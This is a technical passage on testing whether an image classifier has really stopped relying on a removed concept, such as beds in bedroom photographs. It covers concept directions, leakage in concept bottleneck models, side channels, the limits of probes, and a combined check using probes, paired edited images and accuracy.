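The test images should include bedrooms and other rooms, some of each with a visible bed and some without. The other rooms matter because a network that simply predicts "bedroom" more often would appear to improve on both groups of bedrooms. Each bedroom with a bed should also appear with the bed erased, so that researchers can compare the network's predictions for the same room.

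Ordinary test sets contain too few photographs of bedrooms without a visible bed to measure accuracy on them precisely. If Greene's figures apply, about 120 of 1,000 bedroom photographs would lack a visible bed, and an accuracy near 50% on those 120 would have a margin of error of about nine points. With 1,000 photographs of bedrooms without a visible bed, the margin would be about three points.

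The two groups of bedrooms would then help to separate the possible outcomes as the penalty grows.

| Effect of the penalty | Bedrooms with a visible bed | Bedrooms without a visible bed |
|---|---|---|
| The network learns good substitutes | Accuracy changes little | Accuracy rises |
| The remaining evidence is too weak | Accuracy falls | Accuracy changes little |
| The penalty damages other features | Accuracy falls | Accuracy falls |
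| The network still uses the bed | Accuracy changes little | Accuracy changes little |

Repeating the experiment with more training photographs would show whether a loss of accuracy comes from too little data. If accuracy on bedrooms with beds recovers as the training set grows, and accuracy on copies with the beds erased also rises, the network is learning substitutes for the bed. If accuracy on bedrooms with beds stays low and matches that of the network trained on erased photographs, the bed is essential for that set of rooms.

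## Whether the concept has gone when accuracy survives

A network that still recognises bedrooms after training with a penalty on beds may have learned to use nightstands and wardrobes instead, or it may still use beds in a form that the user's check misses. Its accuracy can be the same either way. A check can miss a concept when many filters each encode a little of it, when it reappears as a new pattern or through a closely associated object such as pillows, or when it passes through a part of the network that has no labels.

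### Many filters that each carry a little

Suppose 101 filters each indicate whether a photograph contains a bed, and each is right only 60% of the time. No one would label any of them "bed", but if their errors are independent, a majority vote is right about 98% of the time. Real filters share many of their errors, so combining them would help less, but VGG-16 has 512 filters in its last convolutional layer alone.

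The dispute over object detectors is partly about how often networks work this way. Zhou and colleagues called a filter a detector if more than 75% of the 60 images that activated it most showed the same object. Gale and colleagues applied a similar test to a version of AlexNet trained on ImageNet. In a later layer, they found a unit for which 59 of the 60 most activating images were Monarch butterflies. But these were only 5% of the 1,241 Monarchs in their collection, and the unit's activity was zero for 72 others. The collection contained only images that AlexNet had classified correctly, so the network recognised those 72 butterflies without any activity in this unit.

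The 60 strongest images show what a photograph probably contains when the unit is very active. The full collection shows how many Monarchs the network recognises when the unit is not strongly active, which matters more to someone who wants to delete the concept. Gale and colleagues accept that it is a matter of terminology how selective a unit must be to count as a detector. Removal experiments by Bau and colleagues suggest a middle position, since VGG-16 relied mostly on the 20 most important filters to recognise a class of scene.

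### What a concept direction misses

A concept direction combines all the filters in a layer, so it can detect a concept that no single filter represents. However, *Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) found that these directions are inconsistent between layers, overlap with other concepts and can depend on position in the image. It tested a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and smaller networks trained on Elements, a set of computer-generated images of coloured and textured shapes.

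The inconsistency between layers has a mathematical cause. Let f be the calculation that turns the activations *a* of one layer into those of a later layer. A direction v₁ in the earlier layer has the same effect as a direction v₂ in the later one only if, for every *a*,

f(a + v₁) = f(a) + v₂

Nicolson and colleagues prove that this requires f to be the sum of a linear function and a function that repeats exactly with every step of v₁, which is unlikely in a trained network. In the ResNet-50, linear classifiers detected stripes with more than 96% accuracy in every layer tested. A step along the stripe direction raised the scores for tigers and leopards in a late layer, but made no clear difference in earlier ones. For 14% of the pairs of concept and class in this network, and 23% in Elements, results from at least a quarter of the layers contradicted those from the rest on whether the concept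 supported the class. A user who checks only one layer could therefore conclude that the network no longer uses a concept when another layer would show that it does.

Overlap can cause the opposite mistake. In one version of Elements, only triangles could be red. The red direction then seemed to support the class "striped triangles", although colour was not part of the class's definition. The network correctly classified all 2,374 test images with striped triangles, and Nicolson and colleagues think the network is unlikely to have used red at all.

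The researchers also fitted directions to images in which the concept appeared only on one side. For a class defined as "striped triangles on the left", the direction for stripes on the left had a strong effect, while the direction for stripes on the right often did no better than random directions. Beds fill the lower half of most bedroom photographs, so a direction fitted to ordinary bedrooms could miss a network's response to a bed seen from above or in a mirror.

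### New patterns and close companions

NeSyBiCor penalises filters whose maps resemble a concept vector, and filters can reduce the resemblance by dividing the concept between them. If two filters both produce the map (0, 0, 3, 4) for a bedroom, each has a similarity of 0.96 to the earlier bed vector, (0, 0, 4, 3). If one filter's map then changes to (0, 0, 6, 0) and the other's to (0, 0, 0, 8), the similarities fall to 0.8 and 0.6. The combined penalty is more than a quarter lower, but the two maps still add up to (0, 0, 6, 8).

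Recalibration can detect such changes only in filters that appear in the rules, and even with recalibration, the rules used excluded concepts in 19% of decisions on average. A divided concept can also acquire new labels, so a filter that responds only to the head of the bed might be labelled "pillow".

Pillows are about as common in living rooms as in bedrooms in Greene's collection, so a filter that responded to all pillows would hardly help to tell the two rooms apart. If a network treats its "pillow" filter as strong evidence for a bedroom, the filter may respond mainly to pillows on beds, in which case the network is still using the bed. Testing the filter on photographs of pillows on sofas would show whether it does. The user therefore has to decide, before running any check, which of the objects that usually appear with a bed count as part of it. A headboard probably does, while a nightstand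 is a separate object that the network can use as a substitute.

### Information hidden in the score for another concept

When a user deletes "bed" from a concept bottleneck model's list, the score for another concept, such as "lamp", can still carry information about beds.

| | With a bed | Without a bed |
|---|---|---|
| With a lamp | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Without a lamp | 0.2 | 0.1 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the model detects lamps perfectly. A flexible final layer can also tell from the same score whether there is a bed. Researchers call this leakage. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, measure it for each concept as

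CTL = max(0, [I(ĉ; y) − I(c; y)] / H(y))

where ĉ is the model's score for the concept, c is its true value and y is the class. I(ĉ; y) is the information that the score provides about the class, and H(y) is the total information needed to identify the class. In the earlier example of bedrooms and bathrooms, H(y) is one bit. The true presence or absence of a lamp provides 0.07 bits about the room, while the scores in the table provide 0.73, so the leakage is 0.66. A companion measure, ICL, records how much more the scores reveal about each other than the true concepts do.

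Accuracy is a poor indicator of leakage. Parisini and colleagues compared two models that identified the concepts in a synthetic dataset with 99.3% and 99.5% accuracy, and the classes with 99.0% and 99.1%. They then replaced the concept scores with the true values. The first model did as well as a classifier trained on the true values, but the second did 30 percentage points worse because its final layer depended on the extra information in its scores. The researchers warn that a good result on this test doesn't rule out leakage, especially in models that represent each concept by a vector of numbers.

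A low leakage score can also mislead. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) calculated the CTL of four kinds of model, with one training run each. The score was 0.0523 for an ordinary concept bottleneck model and 0.0017 for an ECBM, which scored low because it predicts the class from the image instead of from its concepts. In *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025) found that the stability of their own measure depended on the classifier used to estimate the information.

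Rounding each score to 0 or 1 before the final layer would remove the information about beds from the lamp score. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes models of this kind as having an ad hoc bottleneck. Rounding doesn't help if the model has a second route from the image to the class.

### Unlabelled side channels

Some concept bottleneck models have such a route by design, called a side channel or residual path, which passes extra unlabelled numbers to the final layer to make up for concepts missing from the list. In *Benchmarking and Enhancing Disentanglement in Concept-Residual Models*, Zabounidis, Oguntola and colleagues (2023) tested how much a classifier of 200 bird species relied on its concept scores and its side channel. They replaced an image's concept scores with the true values or with the scores from another image chosen at random, and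 separately randomised the side channel. The table gives the percentage of images classified correctly.

| Model | Unchanged | True concepts | Another image's concepts | Randomised side channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No side channel | 75 | 99 | 2 | – |
| Side channel without safeguards | 79 | 93 | 75 | 4 |
| Side channel with decorrelated activations | 79 | 96 | 60 | 22 |
| Side channel with a penalty on shared information | 76 | 96 | 19 | 44 |

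Without safeguards, the model was almost as accurate with another bird's concepts as with the correct bird's, so nearly all the evidence it used came through the side channel, even though the concept list was complete enough to identify the species. Deleting a concept from the list would have had little effect on such a model. The two safeguards gave the same accuracy with true concepts, but the other two tests showed that the model with decorrelated activations depended much more on the side channel than the model with the other safeguard.

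Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, measure this dependence by replacing the side channel with a value unrelated to the image. Their Sidechannel Independence Score is the share of images for which the answer stays the same. Models trained only for accuracy scored low, even on a task in which the concepts were sufficient. They then added a training penalty for answers that changed when the side channel was replaced. In a linear model that judged whether celebrities looked young, the penalty lowered accuracy only from 84.94% to 84.75% but changed the evidence the model relied on. Without the penalty, many of the largest weights belonged to unlabelled numbers, while with it the largest weights belonged to concepts such as grey hair.

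*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that some leakage is useful. Given only 22 bird concepts, a model with 500 additional unlabelled numbers reached 73.3% accuracy, compared with 47.6% for a model designed to prevent leakage. The two models detected the concepts almost equally well. The paper calls leakage benign if it supplies information missing from the concept list and still lets a user change the information about each listed concept.

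This is a good argument when a list is incomplete by accident. But if a user deletes "bed" to exclude it, benign leakage would supply the missing information about the bed too. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) likewise found that side-channel neurons compensate for information that the concepts lack. The user therefore has to exclude the concept from any side channel as well as from the list.

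### Why a probe cannot certify removal

A probe is a classifier trained to detect a concept from a network's activations. It can be used to test whether the concept has been removed, but the result is not conclusive whether or not the probe detects the concept.

A successful probe may be detecting the class instead of the concept. Suppose half the test photographs are bedrooms, of which 88% contain a bed, and the other half are rooms without beds. If a layer encoded only the type of room, a probe could still predict with 94% accuracy whether a photograph contains a bed.

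Kumar and colleagues found a similar effect in text classifiers that they trained to defeat a probe. In one task, the classifier predicted whether one sentence contradicted another, and the excluded concept was the presence of negation words such as "never". The probe's accuracy fell only to about the level that the correlation between negation and contradiction alone would allow. Removing the concept completely would give the same figure, but these classifiers still used negation. Kumar and colleagues also prove that a probe can be equally accurate on a layer that has lost a concept and on one that has kept it. Training may produce the layer that kept the concept, because that layer can separate the classes by a wider margin.

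A probe can also fail even when the information is present. Suppose the outputs of two filters have the same sign in photographs with a bed, as in (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and opposite signs in photographs without one, as in (1, −1) and (−1, 1). No straight line separates the two groups, but a small nonlinear network can separate them by comparing the signs. LEACE and the detectors that Klochkov and colleagues used protect only against linear probes.

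The choice of comparison images also affects a probe's accuracy. Nicolson and colleagues trained linear probes on a melanoma classifier to detect medical features of skin lesions. The probes were right 50–65% of the time when the comparison images were random, in some cases no better than guessing, and 60–75% of the time when experts had labelled the comparison images as lacking the feature.

Using a probe to guide removal also risks destroying features that the task needs, even in a classifier that never used the concept. On two collections of tweets, the probe-based method INLP reduced the accuracy of such classifiers to below 60% whenever the concept was correlated with the class.

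Stopping removal when accuracy starts to fall doesn't solve the problem. In one synthetic test, changing the excluded concept at that point altered the predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, more than before any removal. These experiments used text, but the proofs concern activations in general, so they also apply to image classifiers that meet their assumptions.

Kumar and colleagues recommend testing the classifier's decisions instead, with the score

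ψ = |1 − A / A*|

Here A is the classifier's accuracy on examples in which the concept misleads, and A* is the accuracy of a "clean" classifier that doesn't use the concept. For beds, the misleading examples are bedrooms without a bed and other rooms with one. If a network is right on 60% of them and a clean network on 75%, the score is 0.2. They train the clean classifier only on examples with the same value of the concept, such as photographs without a bed. They also suggest applying a removal method to a clean classifier first, because a method that makes the classifier start using the concept is unsafe.

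### What a concept's absence from the rules shows

After NeSyBiCor retraining, the rules used an average of 6.5 of the 512 filters. If "sky" no longer appears in the rules, none of the filters they use has that label. But the network's final layers still use all the other filters, any of which may respond to sky.

A label can disappear from the rules without any change in the filters. If a sky filter and a sand filter separate two classes equally well, the rule learner needs only one of them, and a small difference in the training images can determine which one it uses. The rules also became shorter during retraining, which gave excluded concepts fewer chances to appear.

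Filter labels can also be wrong. NeSyFOLD labels a filter from the ten images that activate it most, an even smaller sample than the 60 that made the butterfly unit look like a detector. A filter labeled "wall" could respond moderately to most beds, and that could be enough to turn it on in the rules.

How much this matters depends on what the user deploys. If the rules replace the final layers, the unselected filters have no effect on the decision, and the main risk is that a selected filter has the wrong label. If the user keeps the network's own final layers, the rules only approximate what the network does. The user could compare all 512 filters with the object outlines, not just those in the rules, but would still miss a concept spread across many filters.

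### Combining three measurements

A sounder check uses a new probe, paired images and accuracy together. The probe has to be new because training may have made only the old one fail. It should be nonlinear, and the user should train it separately on several layers. Early layers retain much of the image, so a probe will usually find beds there. The last layer before the class scores matters most for the network's decisions, because everything that affects those scores passes through it. Running the same probe on the original network and on one trained with the beds erased would show how much the penalty changed.

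The probe's test images should all be bedrooms, half with a bed and half without, so that the type of room doesn't indicate whether there is a bed. Nightstands and pillows may still indicate one. Using two copies of each photograph, one with the bed erased and the other with a different object erased, avoids this. If only the bed were erased, the probe could learn to recognise the filled-in patch.

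If the probe succeeds under these conditions, the layer almost certainly contains information about beds, though the network may not use it. If it fails, this shows only that this probe did not find the information with the images available. With 200 test images, an accuracy of 50% has a margin of error of about seven points, so the test could easily miss a weak trace.

Paired images also show whether the network's decision depends on the bed. The user compares the class scores for the two copies, then repeats the comparison with an unimportant object of similar size, such as a rug, to measure the effect of the editing itself. The scores and answers are a better guide than an explanation that traces the network's evidence to parts of the image. In one of Bareeva and colleagues' tests, the share of VGG-16's evidence traced to a planted green box halved, but the network's accuracy did not improve.

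A network can use the bed and still give the same answer when the bed is erased. Suppose it gives a room 6 points for a bed and 4 for a nightstand, and answers "bedroom" when the total exceeds 3. Erasing the bed then changes the answer only in rooms without a nightstand. The test should include rooms with few other clues, and record changes in the score as well as in the answer. It cannot detect information that the network carries but does not use.

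Both test results need to be read alongside accuracy, because a network that guesses at random would pass both tests perfectly. The table shows the likely explanation for each combination of results, with accuracy measured on bedrooms that have a visible bed.

| Probe finds the bed in the last layer | Erasing the bed changes the scores | Accuracy after exclusion | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
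| Yes | Yes | Unchanged | The network still uses the bed |
| Yes | No | Unchanged | The network uses other evidence but retains a trace of the bed |
| No | No | Unchanged | Other evidence has replaced the bed |
| No | No | Lower | The other evidence is too weak, or the penalty damaged it |
| No | Yes | Either | The probe missed the bed, or the edit removed other evidence too |

The second row would satisfy a user who only wants decisions that don't depend on the bed, but not one who wants the network to retain no information about beds. A probe's failure to find such information cannot prove that it is absent.
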